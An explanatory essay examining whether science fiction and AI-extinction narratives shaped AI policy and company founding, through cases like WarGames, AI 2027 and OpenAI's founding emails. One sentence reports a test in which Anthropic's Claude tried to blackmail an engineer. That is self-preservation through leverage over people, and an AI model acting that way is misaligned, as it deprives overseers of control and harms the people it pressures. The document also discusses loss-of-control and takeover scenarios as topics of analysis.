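# How science fiction and existential-risk narratives shape AI industry and policy

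## The claim that stories steer AI, and how it can be tested

In May 2025 JD Vance, the US vice president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a paper by the previous guest on Douthat's podcast, according to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) identifies the paper as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI.

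Episodes like these are the basis for the broad claim that stories about AI, from films and novels to think-tank scenarios of human extinction, have influenced what companies build and what governments regulate. Critics and supporters of the AI industry mostly agree that stories have had this influence, but disagree about how large it is, which people spread it, and whether ideology or commercial interest drives it.

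Stories may influence four things: what companies build, what officials pay attention to, what laws contain, and what the public fears. The first includes which projects founders start and which dangers they plan for. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a minister can read a scenario and give a speech about extinction without signing any measure, and a legislature can pass a law on hiring software that no film influenced. Evidence that stories influenced speeches therefore does not show that they influenced laws, and a survey of voters' fears reveals little about a company's research plans.

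### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, permanent stagnation counts as an existential disaster even if people survive, but a conventional world war does not, because humanity could eventually recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom shortened the definition to risks that threaten the entire future of humanity.

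An existential-risk narrative is an account of the future in which advanced AI may cause such a loss, whether its author offers it as fiction, forecast or argument. The definition is deliberately wide because the same plot can appear in a novel, a conference paper and a policy report. *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a narrower term for a dated, step-by-step story that its authors present as a likely course of events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says he and his co-authors chose this format because readers find a scenario more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and are more inclined to finish it.

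Several movements are also part of the dispute. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and they are a large source of money for AI-safety work. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most safety regulation. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat effective altruism, longtermism and five other movements as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL. Other critics argue that attention to extinction scenarios reduces attention to harms AI is causing now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Others warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

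### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in a 1965 paper that grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he then remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

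Fiction is thus present at the start of the technical literature, but Good's remark is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. He wrote that few people besides novelists had noticed the idea, without saying that a novel gave it to him.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge reserved the word for the arrival of superhuman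 intellect, the point at which existing models of the world stop working. He quoted Good at length, with an ellipsis in place of Good's sentences about science fiction. Vinge wrote that authors of "hard" science fiction, who extrapolate carefully from technology, were perhaps the first to feel the singularity's concrete impact, because their extrapolations kept ending in something unknowable and close at hand.

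Vinge also said that if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off and no runaway would begin. Good's argument depends on the same step. A machine that can improve on its own design starts an explosion only if further improvements remain within reach. Vinge was fatalistic about politics. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so he thought a law against such machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first.

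Bostrom brought the idea into the study of risk. His 2002 paper ranks sudden disasters that could end humanity in rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in. As an example, he describes a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is devoted to this danger. It argues that keeping such systems safe is hard enough to justify serious research even if they are decades away.

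*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) draws the same line from Good through Vinge to Bostrom and describes it as a tradition that treats superhuman AI as unavoidable. The citations show that ideas passed from text to text, but not that anyone outside the texts acted on them. The texts also support different policies. Good's opening sentence claims that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge thought bans would be futile. Bostrom wanted dangerous technologies slowed, yet in 2002 he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against the other dangers on his list. The same basic plot has therefore served as a reason both to hurry and to be cautious. Anyone who claims that "the narrative" produced a decision has to specify which version did so, and whether it encouraged haste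 or caution.

### How a vision of the future could act on the present

Sociologists of expectations study the effects that promises and fears about a technology have before the technology works. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many scientific ventures depend on the momentum that promises supply, especially before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody can yet demonstrate the product's value. For instance, a laboratory that promises AGI has no AGI to show, but the promise attracts investors, and their money attracts engineers. The investors and engineers then make the promise look sounder to the next investor and more alarming to rivals. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, calls such effects performative, meaning that expectations help create the technical field they describe.

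Expectations can also alter a technology's path by generating concern, caution and demands for regulation. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, credit this point to Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

If this theory is right about AI, money and staff should move after a promise begins to circulate and before the product works. Founders should cite the promise when they justify their spending to backers. Funding should shrink when expectations fall, even if the technology has not changed. Evidence that investment only ever followed demonstrated performance would count against the theory. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technical development as full of informal anticipation as well as formal forecasts. The informal part is difficult to trace because private conversations leave no dated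 documents.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's 2009 concept of the sociotechnical imaginary describes visions backed by institutions. In Jasanoff's later definition, which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, imaginaries are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. One novelist's vision doesn't qualify because it isn't collective, and even a film with a hundred million viewers doesn't qualify if no ministry, budget or professional body keeps its vision in place. The definition mentions only desirable futures, but writers on AI now apply the term to feared ones too. That wider sense is useful here, so an imaginary in this section is a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable or feared future that guides what is funded, built and regulated.

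The proposed mechanism is that each commitment to a vision of AI makes the vision harder to abandon, because investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach call this a "lock-in" effect. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their visions differed culturally, politically and economically.

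If an imaginary guides policy, it should outlast the officials who first promoted it, and its language should recur in budgets and job descriptions as well as in speeches. The imaginary should also differ between countries that face the same technology, since such a difference is hard to attribute to the technology alone. The concept is too easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher who already knows what a government did can nearly always find a vision in its documents that fits. The more convincing studies therefore identify the vision first and then follow what happens to it.

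Agenda-setting is influence over which problems decision-makers attend to, as distinct from which solutions they adopt. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a year and a minister has only so many hours to read, so a vivid account of one danger can move it up their list of priorities without telling them what to do about it. Bostrom had this sort of influence in mind in 2002, when he made raising the profile of existential risks his first policy recommendation and complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about those risks.

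If stories set the agenda, hearings, speeches and commissioned reports should take up a danger soon after a story about it circulates among officials. The resulting laws may look no different, so a statute that doesn't mention extinction does not refute the agenda-setting claim. If officials have a fixed amount of attention, other problems should receive less of it at the same time. Experiments have since tested a version of this idea, known as the distraction hypothesis.

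Vicsek and Pinter distinguish between what the public can picture (imagination) and what it thinks likely (expectation), a distinction that much of the commentary on science fiction misses. Someone may describe a war against robots in detail, and even name films about it, yet consider it very improbable. Counting references to *The Terminator* in interviews or newspapers measures how easily the image comes to mind, but not fear, let alone support for a law.

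### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose a minister reads a scenario and a month later proposes a rule on advanced AI. At least three histories fit those facts.

In one, the scenario caused the proposal. Without it the minister would have proposed something else, or nothing, or the same thing much later.

In another, the minister had already decided and mentioned the scenario only because the audience would recognise it. Such references are common. Introducing his interview with Kokotajlo, Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asks when Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. The question shows that Douthat expects his listeners to know the films, but almost nothing about why he or they hold any particular view of AI.

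The last possibility is that the scenario and the proposal share a cause. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which engineers could also see. If novelists and laboratories turned to thinking machines in the same years, that improvement could explain both. More recently, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes officials' second thoughts about AI safety to the arrival of a new frontier model. A powerful new model can both alarm officials and inspire new scenarios, and people may then credit the scenarios with causing the alarm.

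Dates can rule out a story's influence, because a decision made before the story appeared cannot have come from it. But when the story came first, dates cannot show whether it influenced the decision or whether something else led to both. To tell which, researchers need to compare the decision-makers with similar people who never encountered the story, or find a detail in the decision that could hardly have come from anywhere else.

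| What stories may shape | Evidence that would favour influence | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What companies build | A memo from before the founding that takes a specific design or goal from a story | Founders pick a flattering story afterwards |
| What officials attend to | Officials who read a scenario raise the danger more often than comparable colleagues who did not | Officials who already worry about AI are the ones who read scenarios |
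| What laws contain | A draft gains a provision that only the story's promoters had proposed | Lobbyists with other motives wanted the same provision |
| What the public fears | People whom researchers assign at random to a story report more fear than people who read something else | Outside experiments, fearful people choose frightening stories |

The size of a story's effect also depends on what its audience would have read or watched instead. In *AI #117*, thezvi quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who says that senior politicians and their staff will get information from somewhere. If they do not read a specialist's essay, they will read a news site's explainer or listen to a television commentator. If the explainer would have left a politician with the same worry, the essay has changed very little, even if the politician sincerely names the essay as the source.

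Officials who are unmoved by a scenario don't give interviews about reading it. A collection of anecdotes about readers who changed their minds will therefore overstate the average effect of reading, even if every anecdote is accurate.

### Weighing a single case

These difficulties do not put influence beyond knowledge. They mean that a piece of evidence is worth only as much as it discriminates between the explanations. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, makes this exact:

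posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the story mattered divided by the probability that it did not, as judged before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the story mattered, divided by the probability of seeing it if the story did not matter.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the prior odds that a scenario influenced an official's decision are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A diary is then found in which the official describes a change of mind on the evening after reading the scenario. Suppose also that such an entry would exist in 40% of cases where the scenario influenced the decision and in 10% of cases where it did not. The entry is then four times as likely if the scenario had an influence, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior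 odds of 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. The diary therefore makes influence slightly more likely than not, which is a good deal weaker than what most people would conclude from it.

The answer depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9 would reach 4 to 9, or about 31%, from the same entry. More evidence narrows the gap if it is independent. A second item with a ratio of 4, such as a colleague's separate recollection, would turn odds of 4 to 3 into 16 to 3, or about 84%. Ten newspapers repeating one remark count as one item, and multiplying by 4 for each newspaper would produce unjustified near-certainty.

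Common kinds of evidence differ greatly on this measure. A film reference in a speech has a ratio close to 1, because politicians use such references whether or not a film affected them. A founder's statement that a novel inspired the company has a somewhat higher ratio, but founders like a good origin story and tend to remember events in a way that fits one. An unusual provision that appears first in a scenario and then in a bill could have a high ratio if nobody else had been proposing it. The ratio can also fall below 1, which should lower the odds of influence, when influence on a bill ought to have left traces in the drafts and the drafts are open but contain none.

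In practice most of these numbers will be guesses. The rule is still useful because applying it means considering how often the same evidence would turn up if the story had made no difference, which is the half of the comparison people tend to skip.

### Influence and truth

Whether a narrative is influential is a separate question from whether it is true. A danger that first appeared in a pulp magazine may be real, and a scenario can be wrong even if a careful committee identified it or eminent people read it. The soundness of Good's argument depends on whether machines can keep improving their successors, regardless of the argument's connection to science fiction.

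The fictional origins of a belief can still be a reason to check it. Bostrom argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good stories, a tendency he called "good-story bias". Correcting for it means lowering one's confidence in dramatic scenarios and raising it in dull ones. His example of a dull scenario is sudden human extinction, with no warning and no successors, which would make a poor film. He therefore thought that correcting for the bias might *increase* the total probability of existential disaster. He offered no measurement of how far films distort such estimates, and he described the research on biases in risk perception as ambiguous. If the bias exists, though, it is more a reason to doubt a cinematic machine uprising than to doubt that a system could do something lethal while carrying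 out a badly worded instruction.

According to the sociology of expectations, a forecast can change the outcome it describes if people act on it. A promise of AGI may attract the money that makes AGI possible, and a warning may prompt precautions that prevent the disaster. Years later, it would be hard to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm.

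## Films and novels that reached decision-makers

A work of fiction can influence a decision-maker in three ways. It can raise a question that the decision-maker then puts to officials. It can supply words and images for a danger the person already has in mind. It can also change a decision, so that a directive or bill would have been different, later or absent without the story. A record of the question is enough to show that a film raised it, and a quotation is enough to show that a speaker borrowed its imagery. To show that a film changed a decision, a historian also needs some evidence of what the official would otherwise have done. Most of the best-documented cases, all of them American, lack that evidence.

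### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

On Saturday 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinking he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, that Reagan could not get the film out of his mind. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and recounted the plot to cabinet secretaries and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

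There is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question. The White House (1983) recorded a meeting with congressional leaders of both parties at 10 a.m. on 8 June, the day Kaplan gives. In MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screening, recalls that Nancy Reagan asked almost the same question when the film ended and that the president later mentioned the film to congressmen. The fact that Reagan recounted the plot to his top general also strongly suggests that he had seen the film and remembered it.

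Many writers make a stronger claim. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. Whether that is true depends on what the government would have done without the film, and much was already under way.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Air Force-funded think tank RAND Corporation, warned in April 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers and move around inside them. *Computer Security, Part 2* says that historians of the subject have focused on the conference session he led that year and the 1970 report that bears his name. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) begins its account in 1965. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects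 American ones, took on a larger role in computer security in 1973. By January 1981 the Defense Department had a Computer Security Center.

These NSA dates come from Johnson (1999), *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history that the agency later declassified. Johnson explains NSDD-145 without mentioning *WarGames*. In his account, officials had fought since the Carter administration over whether the Defense or Commerce Department should control communications security. Reagan's people leaned towards Defense, Soviet interception of American communications strengthened their case, and National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid pushed hard for the NSA. Johnson's list of causes is not wholly reliable, since it includes the exposure of the Walker spy ring, and John Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.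 Still, an NSA historian had little reason to leave out a harmless story about a film.

The directive's wording provides another test of the film's influence. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the screenplay, says that its message was to keep humans in the loop on nuclear weapons. The White House directive, formally titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about protecting information and does not address nuclear launch procedures. It presents foreign nations as the main threat and terrorists and criminals as possible ones, and does not mention teenage hackers. It also continues programmes begun under Carter's earlier directive, which it replaces. The instruction that officials start with computers connected to telecommunications systems does fit the film, but Ware had identified that weakness sixteen years before the film came out,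 so the instruction could reflect his influence or the film's.

Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was then the Pentagon's liaison with the agency. Kaplan (2016) names Latham as the directive's main author. The directive made the holder of Latham's post chairman of the new interagency committee and put the NSA's director in charge of day-to-day work. Latham thus had professional reasons to want such a directive, regardless of what films the president had watched.

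The evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question is strong, but the evidence that it changed a decision is weak. The two histories are compatible, because a president's sudden interest could have helped deGraffenreid's group win an argument that had dragged on for years. Kaplan says Reagan's question led to a series of memos, working groups and studies. If the earliest memos cite the question as the reason for work that nobody had planned, the film probably made the directive happen sooner. If they build on existing drafts, the film may have contributed little beyond the anecdote. In either case, the directive's central arrangement, which gave a spy agency authority over civilian computers, didn't last. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to it, and in 1987 Congress took most of that authority away.

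*WarGames* also reached Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal anti-hacking provisions in 1984 watched clips from the film and described it as realistic. Those provisions led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main federal law on hacking. The committees were already considering legislation when they watched the clips, so this is better evidence that the film gave them a shared picture of the crime than that it made them legislate.

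In 1980 Lasker and Walter Parkes, the screenwriters of *WarGames*, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they went to see Ware. He told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home. Ware's warning reached the president through the film, and only because Lasker, whose parents had entertained the Reagans at home, telephoned the First Lady's office to arrange a screening. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases where experts advise on a frightening film in the hope that it will win attention, money or political support for their cause. Such a film can matter a great deal in getting a warning to decision-makers, even if it adds nothing to what specialists know.

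### The novelists and "Star Wars"

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to develop weapons that could shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Bankston says the science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired Reagan's concept.

Both men belonged to the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, which formed around the time Reagan took office. *Space, The Crucial Frontier*, a report in L5 News, a magazine for advocates of space settlement, lists the attendees of the council's first three-day meeting. They included a third novelist, Poul Anderson, along with a former astronaut, aerospace executives, the weapons physicist Lowell Wood and John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". One of the council's aims was to write a space plan for the next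 fiscal year that the Reagan administration would accept.

The council therefore had, or at least wanted, a channel to the government, but officials were also pursuing missile defence on their own. In *Reagan for the Defense*, Isaacson quotes a White House position paper of October 1981 that already included a promise to "develop technologies for space-based missile defense". According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, Robert McFarlane, on the National Security Council staff, worked on a briefing paper with Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, late in 1982, and Watkins made the case for missile defence to Reagan at a lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February 1983, six weeks before the speech.

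The council first met before all of these events, so it could have influenced the initiative, but the events can also be explained without it. The council met in August 1983 to draft a response to the president's initiative, which suggests that its members supported the initiative more than they helped design it. A council paper from before the February lunch would change this assessment if it contained a technical proposal that the Pentagon had not been considering and that later appeared in the official programme.

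Even that would show the influence of the novelists, not of their novels. Niven and Pournelle attended as advocates, alongside engineers who wanted similar things, and they made their case in policy papers. Their fame may have helped them get a hearing. No document ties the March speech to the plot of a particular book, although some people trace SDI to the giant domes in Edgar Rice Burroughs's *John Carter of Mars* stories, which Reagan read when he was young. That resemblance is too loose to show that Reagan had the domes in mind.

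Fiction supplied the vocabulary for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Time reported in 1983 that, after Reagan's speeches, people in the White House were calling the missile-defence passage the "star wars add-on" and staff were jokingly referring to his address on Soviet evil as the "Darth Vader" speech.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas, which ABC broadcast in November 1983, shows how little a story may determine the policy that follows from it. Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted by the History News Network, that the film left him "greatly depressed". Supporters of a nuclear freeze organised campaigns around the broadcast. High Frontier, a group that promoted missile defence, planned a media campaign for 20 and 21 November that offered SDI as the alternative to disarmament. The diary is good evidence of Reagan's mood, but not that the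 film made him favour either remedy, and he had announced SDI eight months earlier. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, though a loyal former aide might be expected to say so.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, required leading developers to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published on the day of the signing, described how Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said of Biden that "if he hadn't already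 been concerned" about AI before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

In the first half of his sentence, Reed takes for granted that Biden was worried about AI before he saw the film, and the timing supports this. The film opened in July 2023. In June, Biden had met civil-society advocates in San Francisco to talk about AI and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers devoted two meetings to the subject, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. Boak and O'Brien trace one part of the order, the labelling of AI-generated content, to Biden having seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

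Two days later, Fortune (2023) stated that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. It relied on the same remark from Reed, a conditional joke about a president who was already concerned, and gave no new evidence.

Reed's remark is reasonable evidence that Biden saw the film and that it added to his unease. It is almost no evidence that the film changed the order, because an aide promoting a new policy would be about as likely to tell the story if the film had made no difference. Every known provision of the order can be explained without the film.

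### A clip from *The Matrix*

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), on American competition with China over AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip he introduced as being from *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had escaped human control, and used it to define AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress," he said. About a minute later he announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

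The congressman was already working on the bill when he played the film clip and announced it, so playing the clip cannot have prompted the bill. He might have had the film in mind when he began, but nothing in the transcript indicates this, and he could have chosen the same clip if he had got the idea from a briefing. Earlier he had also shown a chatbot's reply to a teenager who talked about getting rid of his parents, and news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun.

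In this case, fiction did supply a vocabulary. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner suggests that because human history contains very few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, people use what comes easily to mind, often a film. Experts do this too. Drezner cites the investor Ian Hogarth, who drew on *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about "God-like" AI.

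Images borrowed from fiction can still muddle an argument. Krishnamoorthi moved directly from an AI army that no human controls to claiming that China is trying to "dominate AGI" and will use it to suppress Americans. But if no human controls an AI, China doesn't control it either. The clip let him invoke both fears at once, even though fear of a Chinese-controlled system is a reason to build faster and fear of an uncontrollable one is a reason for everyone to be careful.

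Other speakers raised loss of control without showing a film. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified that day, cited warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi ridicules the clip, which he says was not even from *The Matrix*, but concedes that this kind of thinking can point towards important things.

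### Does science fiction bias AI policy?

One argument in legal scholarship is that policymakers' borrowing from science fiction is dangerous in itself. Films and television have for decades shown computers and robots that disobey, malfunction or try to exterminate humanity, and social-science research indicates that these stories lead audiences to see AI negatively. On this view, the stories make an industry pause, a legal moratorium or a federal licensing agency look more attractive than they should. A moratorium might prove hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing could stifle innovation and make the country less competitive. Policymakers should therefore, on this argument, allow for science fiction's distorting influence before they decide anything.

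The objections to pauses and licences do not depend on the films. A moratorium could be hard to lift regardless of them, and its supporters have to answer that point on its merits. The preference for existing arrangements can preserve restrictions, but it can also keep a country attached to unregulated development after the dangers have become plain.

The argument about bias also requires that audiences' feelings influence what officials propose, and the cases above give little support for that. *WarGames* preceded a security directive, the novelists backed a weapons programme, and Biden's order relied mainly on testing and standards. Krishnamoorthi came closest to proposing a licensing regime when he said that nobody should release AI until people know it is safe. A related legal argument is that new technologies set off a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and restrictive law, going back to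 the printing press and the elevator. If that pattern is real, new technologies can frighten legislators without films about killer robots, and the films explain less of the legislators' response.

A familiar plot can also describe a real hazard. Some legislators suppressed smiles while Reagan recounted a teen thriller, but military computers really were open to intruders, as Vessey learned by asking someone who knew the systems. Simply lowering one's estimate of the danger to correct for the film's influence would have given the wrong answer in 1983. Officials faced with a fictional AI danger can do as Vessey did and ask engineers which parts of the plot could happen.

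### The screenings nobody remembers

Weinberg recalls that the Reagans showed films on Friday and Saturday nights from their first weekend at Camp David onwards. Assuming they spent twenty weekends a year there, that comes to 320 films over two terms. Very few of them feature in stories about policy. Nobody records the evenings when a president watched a film and changed no policy afterwards, so it is impossible to say how often films influence presidents.

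The stories that survive also tend to become less accurate as they are retold. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* says NSDD-145 evolved into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the statute grew out of separate bills in Congress. MEL Magazine's account says privacy concerns stopped the directive's interagency committee from forming, but Johnson describes the committee at work, with its secretariat on NSA premises.

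Some cases in which a film influenced policy may also have gone unrecorded. Officials who got an idea from a film have good reason to keep quiet about it, given how Reagan's audience reacted, and a staff memo is more likely to cite a RAND report than a film like WarGames. A fairer study would start with a complete list of the films a president watched, select those with plots that bear on policy, and look for memos, questions and directives in the months after each one, including the many months that would turn up nothing.

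## What AI companies' founders and documents say about their motives

The founders of AI companies talk freely about what frightened or inspired them. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. He and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, had helped to found it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In April 2026 Musk testified that he wanted to avoid a "Terminator" outcome and reach one like *Star Trek*, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He also told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". By Musk's account, Page, a co-founder of Google, used the word in 2015 for someone who favours humans over digital life.

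Ten years earlier, in April 2016, Musk had given a different reason. He wrote that the power of AI should be widely distributed and that no single company or person should control it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. The two explanations are compatible, since Page's company was the one Musk feared. The earlier one deserves more weight because Musk gave it within months of the founding, whereas in 2026 he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. Even so, he was answering a reporter's question. Messages that the founders sent only to one another are a better guide, although the parties to a bitter dispute released them and parts are blacked out.

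### From a warning to a laboratory

Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. The machine might pursue some other goal that used up the resources people need, without being "the inherently evil sci-fi version". Altman compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

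This is better evidence of a book's influence than most founders' stories, because Altman wrote it before there was a company to promote and his reasoning follows Bostrom's closely. But Altman also recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted, so the book may have expanded a worry he already had.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he went on, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. Together, the blog post and the email contain an argument that has recurred in the industry ever since:

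1. AI that surpasses people could kill everyone, or give whoever controls it power over everyone else.
2. Nobody can prevent its development.
3. The outcome depends heavily on who builds it first.
4. The founders would be more careful, or would share the power more fairly, than whoever would otherwise get there first.

The founders conclude that they should build the technology, and quickly. This conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can prevent it from being built. Someone who shared Altman's fears but thought a ban could work would have campaigned for one. If a ban seems hopeless, those same fears become reasons to build the technology, and the greater the danger, the more urgent it is to do so.

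Altman told Musk that the project would "aggressively support" regulation. The two had been discussing a public letter on the subject, but in June 2015 Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

OpenAI's leaders later defended the claim of inevitability in public. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argue that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building falls every year and the number of builders is growing. They say that stopping those builders would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail. They conclude, "So we have to get it right."

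### Whether another laboratory makes things safer

Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a new competitor may make the others hurry, and the added danger could outweigh the benefit of one careful laboratory in the race.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a rival working without competition would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If careful founders enter the race, the rival cuts corners and its risk rises to 24%, while the founders' own system would carry a risk of 12%. If the founders have a probability *p* of finishing first, the overall risk is:

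12*p* + 24(1 − *p*) = 24 − 12*p* per cent

This is below 20% only if *p* is greater than one third. Founders with a one-in-four chance of winning would raise the overall risk to 21%, even though their system would be half as dangerous as the rival's. Founders would therefore need to know their chance of winning and how much their rivals would speed up, both of which are hard to estimate.

In January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out told Musk that the founders' plan to publish their research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that everyone could share in the benefits without seeing the science. In the meantime, he added, openness helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." The exchange dealt with the danger of publishing but left open whether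 a second well-funded laboratory would speed up the first.

The first was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and others founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. The emails show that OpenAI competed with it from the start. The day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to get the best people. In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course. These messages show that fear of rivals made OpenAI move faster, but they can't show how much OpenAI's arrival hurried DeepMind, because they come only from OpenAI.

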